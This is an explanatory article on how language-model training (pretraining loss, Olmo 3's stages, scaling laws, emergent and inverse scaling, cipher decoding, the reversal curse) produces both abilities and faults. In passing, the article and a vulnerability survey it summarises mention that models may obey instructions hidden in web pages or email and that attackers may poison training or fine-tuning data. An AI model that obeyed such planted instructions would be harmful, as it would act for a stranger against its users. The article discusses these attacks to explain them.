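# How the training of large language models produces both their abilities and their weaknesses

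## How a large language model is trained

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates which text is likely to follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses in its calculations, and current models have billions of them. A training program feeds the network text, measures how badly it predicted each next piece, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The model learns grammar and facts this way, without anyone entering them by hand. After trillions of these predictions, developers use other kinds of training to turn the model into an assistant that can answer questions or write software.

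The same process also gives these models characteristic faults. For example, they invent plausible facts and can follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Explaining these faults requires knowing what data each stage of training uses and what it rewards.

### Tokens and the loss

A model works on tokens. A tokenizer, which is a small separate program, cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and each piece may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or some white space. Common words usually make one token and rare words several. (The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, has built models that work on raw bytes instead, but they are exceptions.)

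In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model's only task is to predict the next token of a document. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, illustrates this with a chunk of five tokens. The first four are the input and the last four are the answers, so the chunk supplies four predictions. A mask prevents each position from using the tokens after it. Nobody has to label the text because it contains its own answers, which makes training on trillions of tokens affordable.

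At each position the model spreads a total probability of 1 over the whole vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the share that went to the token which actually came next:

loss = −ln p(actual next token | all tokens before it)

Training lowers the average of this loss, measured in nats, over all positions. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, 0.25 gives 1.39 and 0.01 gives 4.61. Doubling the probability always lowers the loss by 0.69 nats. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce very large losses. The average loss falls fairly regularly as developers increase parameters, data and computation together, and the formulas that describe this fall are called scaling laws.

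Suppose a phrase continues one way in 70 per cent of its occurrences in the training text and another way in the other 30 per cent. A model that gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while a model that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 has an average loss of 0.93. The model that reproduces the proportions in the text therefore has the lowest loss, whether or not the more common continuation is true. As Raschka points out, the objective has no direct label for factual correctness, helpfulness or following instructions.

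The model writes one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one of the likely candidates and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text.

### What prediction teaches

To lower its loss, a model has to learn more than statistics about neighbouring words. A noun is more likely than a verb to follow "the", so a model that has learned some grammar predicts better than one that hasn't. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a sentence about the actress who played Rose in the film *Titanic*. A model can only give the right name a high probability if it has stored the fact. In another CSET example, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" was too big, and to continue the text sensibly, a model has to work out which object "it" refers to. Similarly, a model that can add will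 give the correct answer to a sum in a school textbook a higher probability than a model that has learned only that some number comes next.

In 2017, OpenAI trained a model to predict the text of product reviews, one character at a time. Its researchers then noticed that part of the network was very good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, though nobody had given it labels for that. According to CSET, this is probably because a reviewer's mood helps to predict how the review continues.

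Training does not guarantee that a model learns the general rule, because memorizing a passage word for word also lowers the loss on that passage.

Many practitioners object to the phrase "next-token prediction" because it understates what training produces. Training adjusts the calculation at each token according to its effect on every later token in the passage, so it reinforces preparation for text much further on. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, found that a model represented a rhyme word before writing the line that would end on it. The later stages of training also score whole answers, and after them a token's probability no longer estimates how often that token would follow in some body of text. The practitioners are right that we can infer little about how hard a problem a model can solve from the fact that it writes one token at a time. But the prediction objective is still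 worth considering when something goes wrong, since pretraining supplies the great majority of the text that shapes the parameters.

### One model from start to finish

Most leading developers do not publish their training recipes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one in full, for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 also released the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training). Olmo 3 is a year old and small compared with the leading commercial models, so its proportions may differ from theirs. The order of the stages is more widely shared, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on another fully open model, lists the same stages.

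**Pretraining.** The larger Olmo 3 model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, with cross-entropy loss as the only training signal. Web pages made up 76 per cent of the mix, academic PDFs 14 per cent and computer code 7 per cent, with mathematics accounting for nearly all the rest. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents, discarded spam, non-English pages and other unsuitable material, and then removed duplicates until 9.7 billion were left. It then deliberately repeated some of the remaining pages, using a classifier to score them for quality and allowing the best to appear up to seven times.

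**Mid-training.** Mid-training used the same loss but different data. Each run used 100 billion tokens. Only about a third now came from web pages and PDFs, more than half from code, synthetic mathematics and question-and-answer pairs, and about 14 per cent from instructions with their answers and worked reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model's average on the team's mathematics tests rose from 48.4 to 69.7. Some of that gain plausibly came from the instructions and reasoning. In a separate comparison, the team ran mid-training with and without them on the same number of tokens, and the mathematics average was 48.7 with them and 43.1 without. A short further stage on long documents then raised the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 tokens to 65,536.

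The result is the base model, which is the model before any post-training. Its behavior depends heavily on the prompt, which is all the text a model receives before it answers, including the user's question, the developer's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents or web pages that the software adds. A base model continues a prompt as if it were the opening of a document. CSET gives the example of a prompt in which the writer announces that they will now produce a Python function for converting temperatures, which the model would naturally continue by writing the function. A polite request for the same function may get nothing useful, because requests on the web are not reliably followed by answers.

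Users of base models often work around this with a few-shot prompt, which gives a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one. After "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:" the most likely continuation is "maison". The examples are enough to make the model translate into French, with no change to its parameters. Olmo 3's base model was already trained on instructions during mid-training, so CSET's contrast probably fits older base models better than recent ones.

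Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. It again learns to predict the next token, though developers often calculate the loss only on the answer, not the prompt. Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers, was trained on about 2.25 million examples. Other open models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the text. About 86,000 of the examples, less than 4 per cent, concerned safety, the category that covers requests a model should decline.

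**Preference training** uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Many developers have people rate answers and train a reward model to imitate the ratings. For its 200,000 Think prompts, Ai2 instead took the better answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the worse one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. It then used direct preference optimisation to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The contrast between the answers mattered more than the better answers themselves. When the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint on the better answers alone, its average over ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas training on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

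Training on pairs can also have unintended effects. Large models tend to write longer answers than small ones, and model judges tend to favour longer answers, so the preferred answer was often the longer one. Training on such pairs made models long-winded. For Olmo 3 Instruct, a sister model meant for quick conversation, the team limited the difference in length between the two answers to 100 tokens in the conversational part of the data. This lowered the mathematics scores at that stage, but the less wordy model did better after reinforcement learning.

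The last stage is **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards**, in which the model generates its own answers and receives a score for each. Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 105,000 prompts in this stage. For 30,000 mathematics problems, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. Another 30,000 prompts set exact conditions on the answer that small functions could test. For 23,000 programming tasks, the system ran the model's code against test cases. The remaining fifth was general conversation, where no such check exists, so a language model graded the answers between 0 and 1. The training algorithm makes an answer more probable if it scored above the average of several attempts at the same prompt.

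The whole sequence took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, and the base model accounted for 47 of them. Ai2 later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on a smaller set of processors and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model at each point:

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
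|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation, graded by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The extra three weeks raised the score on exact instructions by 20 points but lowered the conversation score to its level before preference training. Repeated runs of the conversation test vary by only about 1.2 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Recall of facts also fell, but by less.

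### Abilities and weaknesses

An ability is something useful that a model does reliably in ordinary use. A weakness is a predictable failure, so an odd answer that never recurs does not count.

Some weaknesses cause harm only when an attacker exploits them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) classifies attackers by what they can access. Some can only type prompts, some control a web page or email that the model will later read, and others can insert documents into the training data or supply examples for fine-tuning. Other weaknesses need no attacker. For example, when a user asks for an obscure person's birthday, the model may make up a date. The two kinds require different evidence because researchers can count errors that arise in ordinary use, while the danger of a triggered failure depends on who can supply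 the trigger.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also arrange weaknesses by stage, from data collection to deployment, but a failure may appear long after the stage that caused it. For example, their survey lists hallucination, the confident statement of plausible falsehoods, under prompting and inference, where users encounter it, though its cause may lie in a much earlier stage.

For each case, we ask which feature of training produces the ability, whether the same feature produces the weakness, and how we know. If the same feature produces both, we also ask whether developers can remove the weakness and keep the ability.

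Much of the evidence comes from checkpoints saved during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples about 20 pretraining checkpoints per model, within the first trillion tokens of training, to find the order in which abilities emerge. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions and follows three of the six through the separate stages of post-training. Models of different sizes that share one training recipe can be compared in a similar way. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmicro*, describes a new family of such models, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Comparing checkpoints can show fairly well when a change occurred, but it is worse at identifying the cause, because a stage of training alters many things at once. To identify the cause, researchers need two training runs that differ in a single respect.

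Ettinger and colleagues ran a small experiment of that kind when they prepared the mid-training data. Chat data normally contains special markers that show where each turn begins and ends. When the data included these markers, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 49.43 to 0. When the same chat layout was written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The model had learned to put the markers into its answers, where they interfered with the program that extracts the result. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the markers, which had not appeared in pretraining, rather than from the chat format. The team kept the instruction data, separated the turns with plain line breaks, and did not introduce the markers until supervised fine-tuning.

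## Three-digit addition and the abilities that appear with scale

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a family of eight base models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. All eight learned from about 300 billion tokens of the same mix of text, so size was the main difference between them. Tom Brown and colleagues described the models in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and one of their tests was addition. For each length of number, every model received 2,000 random problems such as "What is 556 plus 497?", with 50 solved examples in the prompt. Only an exactly correct answer counted. The percentages of correct answers were:

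| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Four-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 0.40 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 25.5 |

Nobody deliberately trained the models to do arithmetic. Out of 2,000 three-digit addition problems, the smallest model solved three, the 13-billion-parameter model solved 168, and the largest solved about 1,600.

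To check whether the largest model had memorized the sums, Brown's team searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit problems and found only 17. The model's mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating rather than recalling answers. But the calculation was probably not fully general. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that accuracy in arithmetic depended heavily on how often the numbers in a problem occurred in training text.

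### Scaling laws

OpenAI had good reason to expect that the largest model would predict text better than the others. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had found that the loss follows a power law in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. With enough training text, each doubling of the parameters lowered the loss by the same percentage, about 5%. The paper advised developers to use additional computation mostly to train larger models. With ten times the computation, they should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice, and for two years they built ever larger models while keeping the training text at around 300 billion tokens.

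After training more than 400 models at DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that parameters and text should instead grow at the same rate. Part of the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on smaller amounts of text look less effective than it is.

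Hoffmann and colleagues described the final loss with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having a limited amount of text. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from the training runs. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. By this rule, the largest GPT-3 model needed 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as it received.

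The original estimates contained an error because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph and showed that the constants in the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's two other methods gave about 20. Their corrected constants also give about 20 (E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366). Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found that some of Hoffmann's parameter counts differed by up to 15 per cent from the results of a standard calculation, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

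DeepMind tested the rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about the same computation but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula gives Gopher an extra loss of 0.050 nats for its limited size and 0.132 for its limited text. For Chinchilla, the two figures are 0.082 and 0.075. The predicted total loss therefore falls from about 2.00 to 1.97, even though Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size.

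The rule of 20 gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model on much more text. Olmo 3's larger model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

### From loss to correct answers

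The predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is less than 0.03 nats per token. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0, but Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and sums make up a very small part of that text, so a model could learn to add while its loss hardly changed.

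The scoring method also matters. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, exact-match accuracy rises from 3 to 59 per cent. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds fewer than 5 percentage points, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 26. Over the whole range, the loss on each token falls from 0.69 to 0.11 nats. Someone who looked only at exact matches would see a long period of failure followed by a rapid rise, even if the model had been improving steadily.

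This could explain part of the jump in the addition results. If every answer in the three-digit test had three digits and errors were independent, GPT-3's scores would correspond to roughly 21 per cent accuracy per digit at 6.7 billion parameters, 44 per cent at 13 billion and 93 per cent at 175 billion. That is a much gentler rise than the one in whole-answer scores, from 0.9 to 80.4 per cent. But the estimate is already about 20 per cent at 2.7 billion parameters, so the curve still bends upward after 6.7 billion. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the results don't show how sudden the final rise was.

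### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Three-digit addition fits this definition well, since someone who had seen only the six smallest GPT-3 models would probably have expected the next ones to score around 1 per cent.

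Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued instead, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), that the sudden jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Exact match gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, and multiple-choice accuracy gives none when the model ranks the correct option a close second. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to correct an answer, the improvement looked smooth.

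OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already provided evidence for this view. It measured the loss of GPT-3 models on the correct answers to arithmetic problems and found that it fell smoothly with size. It also tested the models on the names of the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger models favoured George Washington for both questions, as if they were responding to "president" but not to "second". Only the largest got both right. The kind of mistake a model makes can therefore change with size even when the loss falls smoothly.

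Critics of the mirage argument have questioned the replacement metric. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in a test of unscrambling words, edit distance was a poor guide to exact-match accuracy and didn't separate easy questions from hard ones. Counting wrong digits in arithmetic has a similar problem. The correct answer to 556 plus 497 is 1053, and the answers 1054 and 9053 each have one wrong digit, though the first is off by 1 and the second by 8,000. Users who need a sum also usually need every digit to be right.

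Other critics still find jumps with continuous metrics. Wei's team had reported some under metrics that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares checkpoints by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain value. The same was true when the researchers measured performance by the probability of the correct option, or by the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that the choice of metric explains every jump, because both measures are among the smooth ones that proponents of the mirage argument recommend.

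A language model processes text through a series of layers, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve with fewer than a certain number of them. Changing the metric can't remove this threshold. However, the task is artificial, and nobody has shown that GPT-3's smaller models failed at addition because they had too few layers.

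By 2026 the dispute had become largely about whether researchers can predict when a model will start getting answers right. The mirage argument showed that exact-match scoring can make steady progress look sudden, as the five-token example confirms, but it did not show that such predictions are possible. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives some grounds for optimism. When developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, the logarithm of benchmark accuracy follows a simple power law in training computation. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes such forecasts as a challenge, even with carefully chosen metrics.

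*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, argues that if a dangerous ability can appear after a small increase in size or training, testing earlier checkpoints gives only limited assurance about the safety of the finished model. The review also notes that a model's internal workings and its answers can change at different times. So even an ability whose score rises abruptly may have been developing for a while.

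### Tasks on which larger models do worse

In 2022 Ian McKenzie and colleagues announced the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. It produced eleven such tasks. One consisted of multiple-choice questions with a "not" added, so that the wrong answer to the original question became the right one. Larger models tended to answer as though the "not" were absent.

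*Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes this to an easier task within the main one that distracts the model. Suppose that each question has two options. A small model that can't answer the question with or without the negation guesses and scores about 50 per cent. A larger model that knows the answer to the original question but overlooks the negation scores well below 50, because it applies a real ability to the wrong question. The paper also proposes three other causes. In some tasks a familiar phrase from the training text overrode the instructions, in others the models imitated undesirable patterns in that text, and in others the solved examples in the prompt were correct but misleading.

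If the distractor explanation is right, performance should recover once a model can do the real task. Jason Wei and three colleagues at Google tested this in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023), using a 540-billion-parameter model trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with size and then rose again, a recovery the researchers would have missed if they had tested only the contest's models. Performance was still falling on four tasks and rose throughout on one.

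These U-shaped curves may also explain some sudden jumps. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling* groups a benchmark's questions by difficulty. As models grow, performance on hard questions gets worse and then improves, while performance on easy questions improves, gets worse, and then improves again. The two patterns partly cancel, so the average can stay flat. Once performance on the easy questions starts improving again, the average rises quickly.

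Some declines in performance with scale depend on whether a developer adds parameters or training text. The 2021 paper TruthfulQA found that larger models were generally less truthful when answering its questions, which invite common misconceptions. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla scored 43.6 per cent on TruthfulQA without examples, compared with 29.5 per cent for Gopher, which had more parameters but was trained on less text with about the same amount of computation.

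Inverse scaling also appears outside contests. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in ordinary benchmarks on which small models averaged 66.1 per cent and large models 41.5. Such problems made up between 3.9 and 11.3 per cent of each benchmark. The gap may be overstated, because the researchers selected problems on which larger models did worse, and some would meet that condition by chance. Requiring short answers could reverse the ranking, which suggests that some of the large models had the necessary ability but went wrong in longer answers.

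Prompting has a similar effect on models that process images as well as text. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in which a smaller model beat a larger one. When the researchers asked both models to reason step by step, the smaller model's advantage disappeared in the median case. The larger model moved ahead in 101 cases, while the smaller model kept a clear advantage in 96. The larger models recovered 43.5 per cent of the questions they had lost. Step-by-step reasoning therefore removes part of the weakness without giving up the benefits of size, but a substantial part remains. It is hard to say why, since the models in each pair often differed in design and training data as well as size.

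### What scale causes

The GPT-3 results are good evidence that size can produce an ability, because the eight models had the same objective and training text. But they don't show that three-digit addition requires close to 175 billion parameters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested newer base models on simple addition without fine-tuning them for arithmetic. Llama 3 8B answered every problem correctly, Olmo 2 7B scored 99 per cent and Gemma 2 9B scored 98.5 per cent. All three are smaller than GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version.

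Much of the difference probably comes from training. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of the parameters of the largest GPT-3, but it was trained on 1,900 tokens per parameter, which took more than twice as much computation. More text can't fully replace size, though. The smallest GPT-3 was trained on even more tokens per parameter, 2,400, and could hardly add at all. The newer models also learned from different text and divide numbers into tokens differently, so computation can't explain the whole difference. A claim that an ability "appears at" a certain number of parameters therefore holds only for one training recipe.

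Post-training makes such thresholds even less stable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can change a model's performance on a task considerably with no change in pretraining computation. Two developers who start from the same base model may end up with models that have quite different abilities.

Scale also makes a model better at predicting text, whether or not the text is desirable. DeepMind's researchers generated 25,000 passages from Chinchilla without a prompt and had a classifier rate their toxicity. The mean score was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher, so Chinchilla's better prediction made practically no difference to toxicity. Some side effects grow with size, such as the amount of training text that a model can reproduce word for word. Size by itself also gives little protection against documents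 that someone has planted in the data.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that some failures can never disappear. Its central proof pairs each model in a list of all possible models with a question, and defines the correct answer to that question as something other than the answer the model gives. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. The proof rules out a model that is right about everything, but it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong on the questions people actually ask. The paper also claims that failures grow with capability, which the proof can't support because it applies equally to models of every size.

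## Cipher decoding and the pull towards likely text

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu", and the recipient moves every letter back by one to read the message. A person who can undo a shift of 13 can also undo a shift of 12, because only the size of the shift differs.

The same was not true of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave it one sentence in both ciphers and told it the shift each time:

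| Shift | Encoded sentence | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Jryy, vg jnf abg rknpgyl cynaarq sebz gur ortvaavat. | Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning. |
| 12 | Iqxx, uf ime zaf qjmofxk bxmzzqp rday ftq nqsuzzuzs. | Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet. |

The first answer is correct. The second is fluent English with the right number of words and the right first letter, but it has little else in common with the original. Members of online forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and it is over 100 times more common in web text than a shift of 12.

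### Predictions from the training task

McCoy's team argued that a system is shaped by the problem it developed to solve. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on buried food. The traits a system develops for one job can be a drawback when it takes on another. Biologists have argued, for example, that people are prone to back pain partly because the human spine evolved from that of a four-legged animal.

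Language models are first trained to predict the next token of internet text, so the team expected traces of that training to show up when the models were used for other tasks. They called these traces "embers of autoregression", after the technical term for predicting each item in a sequence from the items before it.

They derived three predictions from this. A model should do better on tasks that are common in its training text than on equally simple tasks that are rare. It should also do better when the correct answer is likely text, even if a fixed procedure determines that answer. Likely inputs should help too, but not as much as likely outputs.

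These claims are all comparative. The team argued that a language model will make more mistakes undoing a shift of 12 than a shift of 13, not that it can never undo a shift of 12. They also left post-training out of the analysis, because pretraining lasts much longer and so probably does more to shape a model's basic character.

### The tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The team tested both models on eleven tasks, including counting letters, reversing word order, and translating to and from Pig Latin, a children's code that moves each word's opening consonants to the end and adds "-ay". Most of the tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well on any text.

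To vary how likely the answers were, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with improbable ones, and then shuffled the words within each sentence. One sentence started as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and ended up as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

These are some of GPT-4's scores, as percentages of correct answers:

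| What the researchers varied | Task | More likely version | Less likely version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Joining the first letters of several words, or the second letters | 76 | 3 |
| The task | Sorting words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80 | 32 |
| The task | Calculating 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit), or 7/5 x + 31 | 33 | 0 |
| The answer | Decoding rot-13 | 51 | 13 |
| The answer | Reversing the order of words | 97 | 53 |
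| The answer | Decoding Pig Latin | 83 | 28 |
| The answer | Joining first letters to form a common word, or a rare one | 76 | 67 |
| The input | Encoding a sentence in rot-13 | 21 | 11 |

GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, scoring 82 per cent on one and 80 on the other. Web text mentions those two orders about equally often, but alphabetical order is about 150 times more common than its reverse. Without the number test, the earlier sorting result would be weak evidence, since working backwards might simply be harder.

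GPT-4's accuracy across the full set of shift ciphers follows a similar pattern. The model decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. If the size of the shift determined the difficulty, the score for 2 would lie between the other two. A shift of 1 is the usual textbook example, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. No shift other than 1, 3 and 13 reached 3 per cent.

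GPT-4's performance didn't follow frequency exactly, because it did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on rot-13, the most common shift. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data, so the frequencies are estimates from a public collection of web pages, which may contain a different mix of documents.

The input made less difference than the output, as predicted. For GPT-4, it had no significant effect on reversing words or on Pig Latin. In rot-13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters and moving 13 places forward gives the same result as moving 13 places back. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21 per cent, so it did much better when the ordinary English was the output. The input mattered a great deal in one task, recalling birthdays, where a model can only answer if it has learned that particular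 person's birthday.

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on almost every task but showed the same patterns. Having the models write out their steps made decoding considerably more accurate, but the patterns remained. GPT-4's own difficulty ratings also gave no useful warning of its failures. The researchers asked it to rate the difficulty, from 1 to 10, of 15 questions it had just answered wrongly, and it rated every one 1.

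McCoy's team did not give the same tests to people, who might also make mistakes on a shuffled sentence. The experiments therefore show that probability affects these models, but not how much more it affects them than it affects people.

### A prior combined with evidence

In another test, the researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to an improbable word with a similar spelling, then encoded the result in rot-13. For example, they changed "a bridge of their own" to "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Across the test, both models produced the original, more likely sentence more often than the correct, altered one.

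Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior expectations, accounts for this:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the evidence, or how well the input fits a given answer. The second is the prior, or how likely that answer would be as text without the input. In a cipher with a known shift, only one sentence fits the input, so the prior should make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives several answers some chance of fitting, and the prior then affects which one it outputs.

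In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their", and that the model has learned the cipher only roughly, so that by its estimate "bjy" fits "owl" 90 times as well as it fits "own". The odds are 1,000 to 90, or about 11 to 1, in favour of "own", so the model wrongly decodes "bjy" as "own". If the model had learned the cipher better and "bjy" fitted "owl" 90,000 times as well, the odds would be 90 to 1 in favour of "owl".

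Even rough knowledge of the cipher is enough to decode the unaltered sentence. The code is now "bja", which fits "own" 90 times as well as "owl". The prior also favours "own", so the combined odds in its favour are 90,000 to 1. The same model can therefore seem to have mastered a cipher when someone tests it on ordinary sentences.

When a model hardly knows a cipher, every answer seems to fit about equally well, so its output depends almost entirely on the prior probability of each text. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 sometimes responded with famous lines, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Its answers at that shift were on average 68 single-character changes away from the correct text, compared with 3 for a shift of 13 (rot-13).

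The same prior is useful when the input is unreliable. If the last letter of "a bridge of their ow–" is smudged on a scanned page, "own" and "owl" fit the remaining text equally well, but the prior favours "own" by 1,000 to 1. Even a clearly printed "owl" would probably be a typing error in most documents. This is why models can make sense of misspelled questions and garbled transcripts, and McCoy and colleagues point out that the tendency is desirable when it leads a model to fix typos. It becomes a fault when the user wants the exact text. In one task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, models had to repeat a sentence that contained a typo, and they often corrected it.

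So developers could not remove the model's prior towards likely text without also losing its ability to repair text. They can instead strengthen the evidence, for example by giving the model more practice at the decoding procedure or by letting it run a program that shifts the letters exactly. The prior then determines the output only when the evidence leaves doubt.

### Facts learned in one direction

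McCoy's team used Bayes' rule to describe the problem that a model has to solve. They did not claim that the model multiplies a prior by a measure of fit, and it may solve the problem in some other way. There is good evidence that models don't apply the rule to everything they have learned. If they did, a model that had learned "A is B" could infer "B is A", which models often fail to do.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse* using invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They wrote 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, and paraphrased each one 30 times without changing the order. They presented another 30 facts in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements are reversible. They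 then fine-tuned GPT-3 on all the facts and asked it questions in new wording.

When the question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time and the right description 50 per cent of the time. (Descriptions are longer, so an exact match is harder.) When the order was reversed, it scored 0 per cent on names and 0.1 per cent on descriptions. Given a description in a reversed question, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the same set. The result was the same at every model size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and enlarging the training set more than tenfold didn't help.

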